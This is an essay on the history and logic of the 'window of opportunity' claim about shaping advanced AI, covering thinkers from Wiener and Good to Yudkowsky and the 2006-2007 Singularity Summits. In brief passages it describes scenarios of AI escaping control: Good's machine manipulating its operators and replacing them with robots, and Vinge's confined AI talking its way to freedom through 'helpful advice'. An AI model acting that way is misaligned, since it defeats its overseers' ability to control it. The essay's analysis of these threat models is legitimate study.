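# The claim that time is limited for shaping advanced AI: its history and the arguments for and against it

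## What it means to say that there is a window

The claim that time is limited for shaping advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means that some people can now affect how the technology turns out, but will later lose most of that ability. Tyler Emerson made this claim in August 2007, when he was executive director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian non-profit for the study of safe advanced AI. "We are in a crucial window of opportunity", Emerson (2007) wrote in a conference announcement, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, and he described "temporary but powerful leverage to influence the outcome".

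"Window claim" is a short name for the idea in all its versions. Some are looser than Emerson's. The Long Now Foundation (2007), which had a board member among the summit's speakers, copied this wording from the summit's website: "a window of opportunity to shape how we develop advanced artificial intelligence". This version leaves out the leverage and the word "temporary", though "window" still implies that the opportunity will end.

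### Why there might be a single outcome

Emerson's phrase refers to "the outcome" in the singular, but most technologies don't have a single outcome. Electricity had many, and people are still adjusting them. The phrase makes more sense in light of a view that the philosopher William MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Emerson's institute. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) describes the view roughly as follows.

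On one view, people will at some point in the coming decades or centuries build an AI that can improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes the system better at making further improvements, so each round goes faster than the last. This process is called an intelligence explosion, and it ends in a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. On the fast version of this view, the process might take days or weeks, and the resulting system would be more intelligent than all of humanity combined. How the future goes would then depend on people's preferences if they can control the system, and on the system's goals if they can't.

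Either way, the result might be permanent or nearly permanent. Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or power relations become very hard to change for a long time. MacAskill has in mind a technology that would let the people alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely.

A window claim doesn't need all of this, but it does need some reason to think that the matter will be settled. Someone could doubt that an intelligence explosion will ever happen and still think that a few companies and governments are now settling who will control AI, in ways that later voters won't be able to undo.

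### The five parts of the claim

Spelled out in full, a window claim has five parts:

1. an outcome at stake, which could go well or badly;
2. the actors who have leverage over it;
3. leverage that is greater now than it will be later;
4. a closing event, which is the event or process after which the leverage is gone or much reduced;
5. a date for the closing event, or at least a range of dates.

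Emerson is definite only about leverage, which he calls powerful and temporary. He is less clear about the outcome. He writes that advanced AI could affect every aspect of human life, and the phrase "promise and peril" is in the headline, but he doesn't describe what a good result would look like. By "we" he could mean the institute's staff, the "small group of scientists" he says understand the central issues, potential buyers of the 50-dollar tickets, or the human race.

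He does not say what event would close the window, or when. A reader might guess that the event is the arrival of self-improving AI, because the release's opening questions include "How far are we from self-improving AI?", but that was a question for the speakers to debate. He comes closest to giving a date when he calls AI a "critical 21st century issue", and in 2007 the century had more than ninety years left. In the same release, the investor Peter Thiel, who was to host the event, remarked that AI was taking longer than many people had expected.

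A conference announcement can't be expected to explain such a claim in full, and leaving out the date was arguably more honest than inventing one. But if nobody names the event that would close the window, nobody can later check whether it has happened, and people can repeat every year that the window is crucial.

### Leverage as a curve

Leverage is how much a given amount of effort changes the chance of a good outcome. Suppose that a year's work by ten people would raise that chance from 50 per cent to 50.1 per cent. Their leverage is then a tenth of a percentage point per ten years of labour. In symbols, for a small amount of effort Δe at time t,

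L(t) = ΔP / Δe

where ΔP is the resulting change in the probability of a good outcome. Anyone who makes a window claim is saying something about the shape of L(t): it stands higher now than it will after the closing event.

The simplest shape is a cliff. Leverage, L, stays level until some date T and then drops to almost nothing, as it might if a hostile superintelligence took over in a week. The alternative is a slope, on which leverage declines gradually as firms grow, habits become fixed and laws accumulate. On a slope the closing "event" is a process, and people can disagree in good faith about which year to call T. There may still be a point of no return, after which the closing can no longer be reversed, and people may pass it without noticing.

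The closest idea in philosophy is MacAskill's account of influential times. He defines a time's influence as how much good someone can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly (as opposed to investing it) at that time. His earlier blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), compares the present with another date by asking whether you would rather give an extra unit of resources to an altruist living now or to one living then, where both care mainly about the long-run future. The time you choose is the more influential one. MacAskill measures expected good, whereas L(t) counts only the probability of a good outcome, so the two measures stop being equivalent once outcomes have more than two grades. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022), Mogensen replies that MacAskill's definition leaves important ambiguities unresolved.

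Two of MacAskill's refinements apply directly here. First, influence belongs to a particular person at a particular time. A farmer in the Central African Republic may live through the most important decade in history and have no access to its opportunities, so it matters that Emerson doesn't explain who "we" are. Second, influence depends on knowledge. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who lived at a pivotal moment and could have changed the whole human future, but who had no usable influence because they had no way of knowing this.

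Knowledge complicates the curve, because it tends to move in the opposite direction from control. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, made this into a well-known dilemma. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", runs his sentence as Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes it, and by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. One reason, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, is that groups with an interest in the technology have by then grown up around it. With some invented numbers, and on the crude assumption that leverage is control multiplied by the chance of using it well, the dilemma looks like this:

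| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the outcome still open to influence | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of picking the right action | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Leverage (the product) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Control falls throughout, but leverage peaks in the middle. Someone in the period covered by the early column could therefore accept that "we are losing control of the technology" while rejecting the claim that "we are losing leverage over it."

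### When leverage gives a reason to hurry

Urgency is the practical conclusion that effort should be made now rather than later. It doesn't follow merely from there being so much at stake and so much we can do about it, though people often infer it from that. If our leverage is enormous this year and will be just as enormous in ten years, effort made in ten years will achieve the same thing.

In fact the patient may do better. Money grows when people invest it, and so can a movement, if its members spend their time recruiting. If resources grow at a yearly rate r and returns don't diminish, acting now beats waiting t years only if

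L(0) > L(t) × (1 + r)^t

MacAskill notes that at a real return of 5 per cent, a sum grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries. Over twenty years it grows about 2.65-fold, so spending now is better than investing only if leverage falls below roughly 38 per cent of today's level in that time. The chance to learn can be another reason to wait. If you have a 60 per cent chance of using your resources well and a successor would have an 80 per cent chance, MacAskill advises passing them on, other things being equal.

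If everyone knew the date T of a cliff for certain, and the curve were level until then, the best moment to spend would be shortly before T. A cliff is therefore a reason to hurry only if T is uncertain and might come soon, or if useful work takes years to finish. How long it takes varies with the work. Toby Ord, in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, argues that some labour against existential risks is worth more early (setting the direction of a field, or helping it grow) and some is worth more late, when people can see the problem they are facing. There may be no single curve for "AI safety work", so an argument for founding a field this year may not support writing its detailed rules this year.

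### Four claims that sound similar

The statement that advanced AI is near can help to date a window, but it doesn't imply that people now have special power to shape the outcome. In February 2007, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the science-fiction writer Vinge (2007) called it plausible that technology would "in the fairly near future" produce creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, an event he called the Technological Singularity. He said that such a future made long-term thinking almost by definition impractical, and he did not conclude that his listeners had special power over it.

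Living in a dangerous period doesn't by itself give people leverage either. MacAskill makes this point about the "time of perils", Carl Sagan's name for a period in which a civilisation has the means to destroy itself and hasn't yet learned restraint. He argues that such a period matters for deciding what to do only if people living in it can do an unusual amount to reduce the risk.

Emerson conflates the window with neglect: "Only a small group of scientists are aware of the central issues." Neglect is a fair reason to expect that a newcomer will achieve a lot, since the easiest work has not been done. As others join, each extra person adds less, but the window has not closed, because the outcome is as open as before. The economic model that MacAskill borrows from Philip Trammell has separate terms for how fast returns diminish as spending rises and how good the opportunities of the time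 are.

A window for shaping AI is most likely to be confused with a period when a policy is popular, because political scientists use the same phrase for that. John Kingdon studied American federal policymaking and published his account in 1984. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*, he saw three more or less independent streams of problems, solutions and politics. Problems gain and lose attention, often after a dramatic event. Specialists work on solutions for years, frequently before anyone has asked for them. Politics includes the national mood, elections and who holds office. A "window of opportunity" opens when all three streams meet, and advocates who have a proposal ready can attach it to the problem of the day. In Kingdon's account, most such windows close before anyone uses them.

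Kingdon's window, like Emerson's, is brief, open to particular people and favourable to those who act quickly, but it comes round again. Hudson's *Policy Windows* quotes a description of Kingdon's comparison with a space launch, in which a crew that misses the alignment waits for the next one. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon as saying that those who miss their chance "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along". For example, support for stricter American gun laws jumps after a mass shooting, and public interest generally fades within a month. Campaigners who are too slow lose time, perhaps years, but they can still get another chance to change the law.

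The two kinds of window can still interact. If Congress takes up AI seriously once a decade, and the closing event is eight years off, the next policy window may well be the last one before that event. That would be a reason to hurry, but the argument would need evidence about when the next policy window will open and when the closing event will happen.

### Critical junctures

Another concept from political science, the critical juncture, is closer to the window claim. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen 2007) defines it as a fairly short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect some later result than choices made before or afterwards. The usual constraints on powerful actors loosen, more options become feasible, and whatever those actors choose starts a process that narrows the options of those who follow. The paper gives the small example of which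 side of the road traffic keeps to. After some years of uncertainty, officials in Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread it across much of Europe.

Three of Capoccia and Kelemen's conditions for a critical juncture also help to define a window. First, a juncture must be short compared with what follows it, so a decade can be a critical juncture for a result a century later but not for a result the year after. Second, a juncture is always a juncture for a particular institution. A period that remakes a country's party system may leave its constitution unchanged. Similarly, the window for influencing how companies train AI could close while the window for influencing AI law stayed open, and a speaker who says only "AI" hasn't specified which is meant. Third, a juncture doesn't require change. It was real if people could have changed course, considered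 it and decided against it, so a decade without change is only weak evidence that there was no window.

They also distinguish critical junctures from tipping points. When a cause builds steadily until it crosses a threshold, the result becomes more likely each year, and there is no short period in which decisions matter more. Some accounts of AI describe this kind of cumulative change, and "window" may be the wrong metaphor for them.

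The definitions of a critical juncture share a concern with what Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, calls "distal historical causation", the effect of events in the distant past on later results. Scholars of these junctures can work backwards from known outcomes, but anyone who makes a window claim about AI is trying to recognise a juncture while it is happening.

### Two test cases

Suppose astronomers discover a comet that will hit the Earth in eight years, and no rocket that anyone could build by then would move it. The danger is extreme, close and precisely dated. Leverage over the impact is nil today and will be nil in year seven, so nothing falls and there is no window. (People could still dig shelters. They would then have leverage over a different outcome, the number of survivors, and there might be a window for that.)

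Now suppose that the comet is due in 150 years, and that a gentle push within the next ten will turn it aside. A gentle push needs well over a century to move the comet far enough to miss, and a later push would need more force than any available engine could supply. This case has all five parts: the outcome is the impact, the actors are the space agencies, their leverage is high, it is about to fall, and the window closes in the year when the necessary push exceeds what the engines can supply. The task is therefore urgent, although nobody now alive will see the comet arrive. It would not be urgent if engines were going to improve faster than the necessary push grew, so a claim that there is a window always includes a forecast of what later people will be able to do.

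The date that matters in this case is the tenth year, about 140 years before the impact. With AI, too, the window may close at a different time from when the technology arrives. A person could consistently expect superintelligence only in 2100 and think the next ten years are decisive, or expect it in two years and think it is already too late to influence it.

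## Calls to hurry before 2006

Mathematicians, engineers and science-fiction writers had been warning that time was short for nearly half a century before Emerson did, but they disagreed about what people should hurry to do. Some wanted engineers to build a machine cleverer than any human as early as possible. Others wanted researchers to give up the work before it went too far, or wanted someone to learn how to control such a machine before it existed. These aims conflict, because building the machine a year sooner leaves a year less to make it safe. Even so, the statistician I. J. Good held two of them at once, and Eliezer Yudkowsky moved from one to another in less than a year.

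### Wiener on slow people and fast machines

The case for doing safety work in advance goes back at least to a lecture that Norbert Wiener gave in December 1959. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people might lose control of a machine simply because they are slower than it is, just as a driver who reacts too late hits the wall however good the brakes are.

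Wiener's evidence came from checkers programs. A program gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move. It periodically stopped playing to review earlier games and adjust the weights to match winning play. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. That didn't make it more intelligent than its programmer, and he expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time. But the programmer could no longer follow all the reasons for its moves, and might work them out only after the game.

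Being able to switch a machine off is therefore not enough. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls because he can't feel the position of his body. Similarly, the owner of an automated bottle factory can stop production whenever he likes, but if he has programmed the factory for maximum output, he may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

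In this argument, the time for shaping a fast machine ends when someone starts it. Each machine has its own window, which doesn't close on a fixed date, so builders who want another ten years to think can take them. This is a weaker claim than Emerson's, which concerns a single outcome for everybody. The two claims match only if one machine could decide the outcome for everybody, and Wiener did give an example. He thought armies might well use learning machines to decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. They would have to train these machines on war games, since enough experience of real nuclear war would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

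The factory owner could easily solve this by making the machine stop every week and wait for his approval, and he would lose little besides some output. Wiener's argument is stronger when waiting gives a rival an advantage, as in war. Wiener distrusted haste, and he called it naive to assume that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

### Good's case for building early

I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War and helped build and run some of the first electronic computers. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". By "ultraintelligent" he meant roughly what later writers call superintelligent.

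Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had sketched how engineers might get there. He thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, the same methods would probably produce one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and a little more money would produce a baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

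In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on AI, the documentary maker James Barrat suggests why Good tied human survival to the machine. He interprets Good as thinking that nuclear weapons, war and pollution were problems too hard for human minds. Good did write that the machines might solve the problems "created by microbes and men", as well as the new ones they would cause themselves. If Barrat is right, Good feared a catastrophe unrelated to AI and thought the machine had to be built before it happened. This is still a claim that time is limited, but the time is for getting help from AI, and people would miss the chance by building it too late.

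Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that people who quote the passage often drop this condition, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, a page of extracts from the paper, does leave it out. The machine would have to be docile before it could tell people how to control it, so they would have to solve at least the first part of the problem without its help. Good does not address this difficulty in the passage.

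A timeline of early writing on the subject in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) quotes a 1959 paper in which Good said that the machines might bring about either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In the 1962 essay, he wanted there to be only one such machine in the end, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he supposed, without explaining why, that the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

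By 1970 Good was also calling for haste about safety. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he proposed an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. He hoped, in a passage that lukeprog quotes, that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He argued that even if the machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the consequences would be so large that it was not too early to think about it. He also argued that a power switch would not be a sufficient safeguard. The machine could recommend who should operate it, suggest paying them well, and pick older men who weren't afraid of losing their jobs, then later replace them with robots. So people would have to pay attention to the machine's motivation, "just as we should with politicians".

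Good later came to doubt his own opening sentence. In biographical notes from 1998, which Barrat found among his papers, he said that he had written it during the Cold War and now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Rivalry between states had also been part of the background to his original position, since in the 1960s it threatened a disaster from which the machine might save people.

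In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec gave a version of the argument for building that did not rely on the Cold War. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, he accepted that intelligent machines threaten human existence but said that people had very little choice about rushing towards them. Sooner or later a deadly virus would evolve, an asteroid would hit the Earth or the Sun would expand, and a larger and more competent culture would have a better chance of coping. These dangers are a reason to build the machines eventually, but the Sun's expansion is a poor reason to rush, because it is billions of years away and a century spent on precautions would make no difference. The virus is a better reason, because it could come much sooner.

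### Vinge on what people could still choose

Vernor Vinge was more hopeful about influencing such a future in the 1990s than in 2007, when he called long-term planning for it almost impossible. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He asked whether people could avoid this and, if not, whether they could guide events so as to survive.

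Vernor Vinge argued that laws couldn't stop advances in automation, because each one gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Vernor Vinge’s*). He also didn't expect people to be able to keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own houses by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

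Yet Vinge also wrote that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions", and that people could make things happen in less harmful ways. He compared the event to an avalanche that small things can set off. If the comparison holds, people have leverage before the slide starts and very little afterwards. His paper therefore contains something close to all five parts of a window claim, fourteen years before Emerson's announcement: human survival is at stake, the people who start the process have leverage, and they lose it when superhuman intelligence arrives, which he expected within about thirty years. He was vague about which initial conditions they ought to establish.

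Vinge's argument shows that a country gains little by banning the technology alone, but not that a ban would fail if all the countries able to build the technology joined it and could check on one another. To conclude that nobody could prevent the event, he also had to assume that such an agreement was impossible. Competition alone doesn't make it impossible, since rival states have sometimes agreed to limit their weapons.

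### Joy's proposal to stop

Demands to stop are older than electronic computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler called for people to declare "war to the death" against machines at once and destroy every one of them. He expected machines to become the superior race only "in the course of ages", as lukeprog quotes him, but he urged haste because he believed people were adding to the machines' powers every day. His argument resembles the case of the comet that people must push a century and a half before it arrives.

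Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a more practical proposal. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) dated his unease to a conference in autumn 1998, where he had met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. He had already given a short version as a talk in October 1999. In *Technology and humanity reach crossroads*, Joy predicted that computers a million times more powerful than the personal computers of the day should be available in quantity by 2029.

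Joy worried that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) might together make humans an endangered species. He proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He based his warning on the experience of the physicists who built the atomic bomb, which he thought showed how fast such work can move and how "a process can take on a life of its own". He didn't think it was too late to change course, but he believed the last chance to take control was approaching quickly.

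This is also a window claim, but with a different closing event from Vinge's. Joy thought the chance to choose might disappear well before any superhuman machine existed, once the knowledge was widespread and the work had enough momentum. Someone who agreed with him should therefore act sooner than someone who agreed with Vinge, even if both expected the machine in the same year.

Replies came within weeks. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published on the Extropy Institute's website on 7 May, called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and said he had ignored people who had already thought hard about these technologies. Only the first criticism bears on his conclusion. Vinge's point about laws gives it some support, because researchers who relinquish a technology leave it to those who don't. But Joy could answer that the atomic scientists had also thought they had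 no choice. The disagreement is partly about whether enough people would give up the work together, which neither side could settle by argument in the spring of 2000.

### Yudkowsky's change of aim

Yudkowsky began firmly on the side of haste to build. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay that he first put online in 1996 and later revised, he asked what would happen once AI systems did the research that makes computers faster. Suppose that the speed of computers doubles after every two years of research work. The first doubling after AI reaches human level takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months. The times add up to

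2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

so on paper the speed becomes infinite within four years. The argument assumes that thinking is the only thing that takes time. Researchers also need to build factories and run experiments, and these don't speed up merely because the researchers do.

He also complained in the essay that about 150,000 people die every day. If a superintelligence could end death, a day's delay would mean about 150,000 more deaths, and a year's delay about 55 million. This gives a reason to hurry even if people would have just as much leverage later.

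In 2000 he wrote *The Singularitarian Principles*, which described a Singularitarian as someone who believes that superhuman intelligence is possible and would be good for the world, and who works to bring it about. That same year he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute originally aimed to speed up the development of AI, but it would later announce a "crucial window of opportunity" to influence the outcome.

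Within eight months Yudkowsky had begun to worry. He had been enthusiastic about a benevolent superintelligence, but now saw that high intelligence would not automatically make a machine benevolent. He turned from how to build powerful AI to how to build what he called "Friendly AI", and in 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*.

Changing that one belief reverses the calculation about lives. If intelligence guarantees kindness, the fastest programme is also the best, but if it doesn't, hurrying can be dangerous. About six billion people were alive in 2000, so if finishing a year sooner raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would cause 60 million deaths on average, more than the 55 million it could prevent. This counts only people alive at the time, and anyone who also cares about later generations will accept a much longer delay for a much smaller reduction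 in risk.

### Bostrom on which technology should come first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general reason for doing the safety work in advance. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential, and he included a badly programmed superintelligence among these risks. People usually learn to manage dangerous technologies by trial and error, but Bostrom pointed out that this can't work for existential risks because there is no second attempt.

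Bostrom proposed that people try to change the order in which technologies arrive rather than halt development. They would delay the dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against them. Superintelligence may belong in both groups. In his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that a superintelligence could help people deal with the dangers of nanotechnology, and that the least risky course overall was therefore to build it with great care but as soon as possible.

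Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 20 per cent risk of extinction, and that a safe superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and their chance is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. If superintelligence comes first, they have to survive only that, and their chance is 80 per cent. But hurrying may itself make superintelligence more dangerous, and a rise in its risk from 20 to 36 per cent would cancel the whole advantage. So "with great care" and "as soon as possible" are in tension, and how far to hurry depends on how quickly the risk grows when builders have less time.

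Good's argument for early construction has the same structure, with nuclear war in the place of nanotechnology.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom also wrote that it could take a long time to reach roughly human-level AI, but that going from there to superintelligence might take much less. AI could spread quickly because it is software, and once the first system exists, a further copy costs almost nothing apart from the hardware. Good had made a similar point in 1965 about the cost of going beyond human level. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, they could make it ultraintelligent for twice the cost. If either was right, people could learn little from years of slow progress about how much time they had left.

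### Where these ideas circulated

Many of the people involved knew one another. The Extropians, a movement of technological optimists, started a mailing list in 1991, and lukeprog credits its members with many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so it is hard to tell who first argued for what. The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that promoted nanotechnology, held gatherings for a similar audience.

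From 2003 to 2005 the Accelerating Change conferences at Stanford brought the subject to a wider public. Vinge spoke at the last of them, and in the notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* he distinguishes two speeds at which the transition to superhuman intelligence might happen. In a "soft takeoff" it takes years, and people may disagree even about when it began and ended. In a "hard takeoff", which Vinge calls "a Very Bad Thing", it takes a very short time, perhaps less than 100 hours, with no obvious signs beforehand.

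The distinction affects what people should hurry to do. During a soft takeoff, they could watch early systems go wrong, correct them and still have time to change the rules, so some of the safety work could wait until the transition had started. A hard takeoff lasting 100 hours would leave no time to convene a committee or found a research field. Anyone who took a hard takeoff seriously therefore had to want the safety work finished before it began, and no one would be able to predict the date.

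## The Singularity Summits, 2006 to 2012

The Singularity Institute brought these ideas from mailing lists to public audiences through the Singularity Summits, a conference it ran every year from 2006 to 2012. Emerson's sentence about a window of opportunity was publicity for the second summit. But most of the speakers came from outside the institute, and they disagreed about whether action was urgent and, if so, what people should do.

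The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute has been called since 2013, says on its page *Singularity Summit* that it founded the series with Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel. In a press release reproduced in *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), the institute credited Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel. Kurzweil was the best-known writer on the singularity and had published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Thiel had co-founded PayPal and ran the hedge fund Clarium Capital Management. In Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a blogger on life extension admired how Emerson had turned the institute from a "force-of-will personal venture" into a professional advocacy group with Thiel as its adviser and patron.

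### Stanford, 2006

Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program hosted the first summit at the university on 13 May 2006. Admission was free, and *Singularity Summit at Stanford*, an event listing by michaelroyames (2006), gave the capacity as around 1,800 seats. The press release that Yudkowsky (2006) circulated in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* lists Clarium, Kurzweil's website and the biotechnology company United Therapeutics among the co-sponsors. A commenter on the 2008 announcement wrote that the 2006 event had cost 110,000 dollars, all paid by the institute and the sponsors.

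Kurzweil gave the keynote. He believed that technology advances along smooth exponential curves and that he could project them forward. In the press release he predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test by holding a typed conversation well enough to seem human. He said that by the 2040s civilisation would be "billions of times more intelligent".

This picture leaves little room for the idea that time to shape AI is limited. If the date follows from the curve, nobody's efforts will move it far. Kurzweil also expected people to merge with the machines (Bailey 2007, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*), so there would be no separate party to take control from them. Even so, the advertised questions for his talk included how humans would stay in control.

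Nick Bostrom was much less confident. His talk, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published as *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), went through the few existing estimates of existential risk. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk at 30 per cent over 500 years, the astronomer Martin Rees at 50 per cent over a century, and Bostrom himself at 25 per cent. He admitted these numbers were more or less "grabbed from a hat", and that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. But he thought even a 1 or 2 per cent risk would deserve attention. He blamed the neglect of these risks partly on people's poor sense of scale. In one experiment, people offered 80 dollars on average to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, 78 dollars to save 20,000 and 88 dollars to save 200,000.

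Bostrom set aside natural hazards such as asteroids, because humans had already survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. He thought the bigger risks came from human activity, so people could in principle reduce them. But he said "we don't really know" how, because a plan that sounds good may raise the risk. He suggested research, new institutions and efforts to prevent particular dangers, such as work on Friendly AI, but didn't claim that these were the best options. He thought much of the outcome was still open but that people had a low chance of picking the right action, which is a reason to spend early effort on finding out what it is. He gave no deadline. He said a badly programmed superintelligence was easier to imagine in a rapid take-off but could also be a threat in a more gradual one.

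Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, asked only that the Singularity be investigated. He said it might well seem a wild idea, but it raised such serious questions, and seemed to be approaching fast enough, that scientists and engineers had to try to work out what was coming. He thought it would be "hugely irresponsible" not to. Emerson used this statement to advertise the next year's summit. It supports urgency about investigating the claim, but someone could agree with it and still expect the investigation to find nothing to worry about.

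The environmental writer Bill McKibben spoke from Maine as a life-size projection. In his book *Enough* (2003), he had argued that people should stop short of re-engineering themselves. The title of his summit talk, "Being good enough", suggests the same case for restraint. That case challenges an assumption shared by Kurzweil and many of the institute's supporters, that a good outcome includes superintelligence. If McKibben was right, people should use whatever leverage they had to decline the technology, and teaching scientists to build it safely could be a distraction. Todd Davies of the Symbolic Systems Program had said in the press release that some people were working to hasten the Singularity while others thought it unlikely or dangerous, and the organisers included both groups among the speakers.

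### San Francisco, 2007

The second summit was held at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco on the weekend of 8 and 9 September 2007. Its theme was "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity". Tickets cost 50 dollars and included two lunches and an evening reception. Emerson said that such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars, and that he had kept the price low to attract a large audience and make more people aware of the issue. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* describes the party for perhaps 100 people at Thiel's house that opened the summit.

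Estimates of attendance differ. Bailey, who reported on the summit for *Reason*, put it at about 600. Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, gave a figure of about 1,000, including more than 40 media outlets. The commenter on the 2008 announcement put ticket sales at 50,000 dollars, the price of 1,000 tickets, which supports the higher figure. But these are round numbers, and some ticket buyers may not have come.

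Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of the company iRobot, gave the opening keynote, "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". Long extracts appear in goatchurch (2007), *The Panasonic Professor*, a post on a science-fiction blog. Brooks expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind, to arrive eventually, and pointed out that he had said "when" and not "if". He complained that people imagine it arriving in a world otherwise like today's, and compared them to the Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloons. According to Corwin (2007), *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, he said that those Parisians had no basis for thinking about aircraft noise or crowded skies. Brooks suggested that by the time AGI exists, many people may have neural implants, and there may be no clear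 line between "us" and "them".

If Brooks was right, some of people's 2007 preparations for AGI would not suit the world in which it arrived, but society would have many chances to respond. His view makes a single decisive moment less likely, and he thought someone was about as likely to create AI by accident as to accidentally build a Boeing 747 in their back yard. His argument does not rule out people losing their leverage gradually over the same period.

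Brooks was not sceptical about progress in general. Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit* reports that he compared a robot cart that took six hours to travel 20 metres in 1978 with Stanley, Stanford's robot car, which drove an entire desert race in about the same time. From this he calculated that the distance a vehicle could drive itself had doubled every two years. He also considered one decision urgent: whether to let robots choose their own targets. Some companies were already putting guns on remotely operated military robots, though he said his own company's had none. He said "now is the time to act", and he wanted governments to put the matter into the Geneva Conventions. This window claim is narrower than Emerson's, and clearer about what the decision is and who should make it.

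Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, questioned whether progress as a whole was accelerating. According to Bailey, he said that world output had grown at a steady rate of about 1.6 per cent a year over the past century, and that life expectancy hadn't accelerated either. He also gave an example of a forecast that had greatly underestimated progress. In a 1986 novel set 1,500 years in the future, Arthur C. Clarke had imagined a library of a few billion pages that one person at a time could search, getting an answer in tens of seconds. About twenty years later, Google stored tens of billions of pages, and tens of thousands of people could search them at once and get answers in tenths of a second. Kurzweil replied that his claims were mainly about information technology, and that output figures didn't reflect how much better the products had become.

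Norvig's figures matter more for some ideas of the Singularity than for others. In another talk that weekend, Yudkowsky separated three: that technology accelerates along predictable curves, that nobody can foresee what happens after smarter-than-human minds appear, and that intelligence which improves itself will grow explosively. He said the three support one another but none implies or requires the others. Steady growth in world output is evidence against a general law of acceleration, but it is little evidence about whether a machine could redesign itself.

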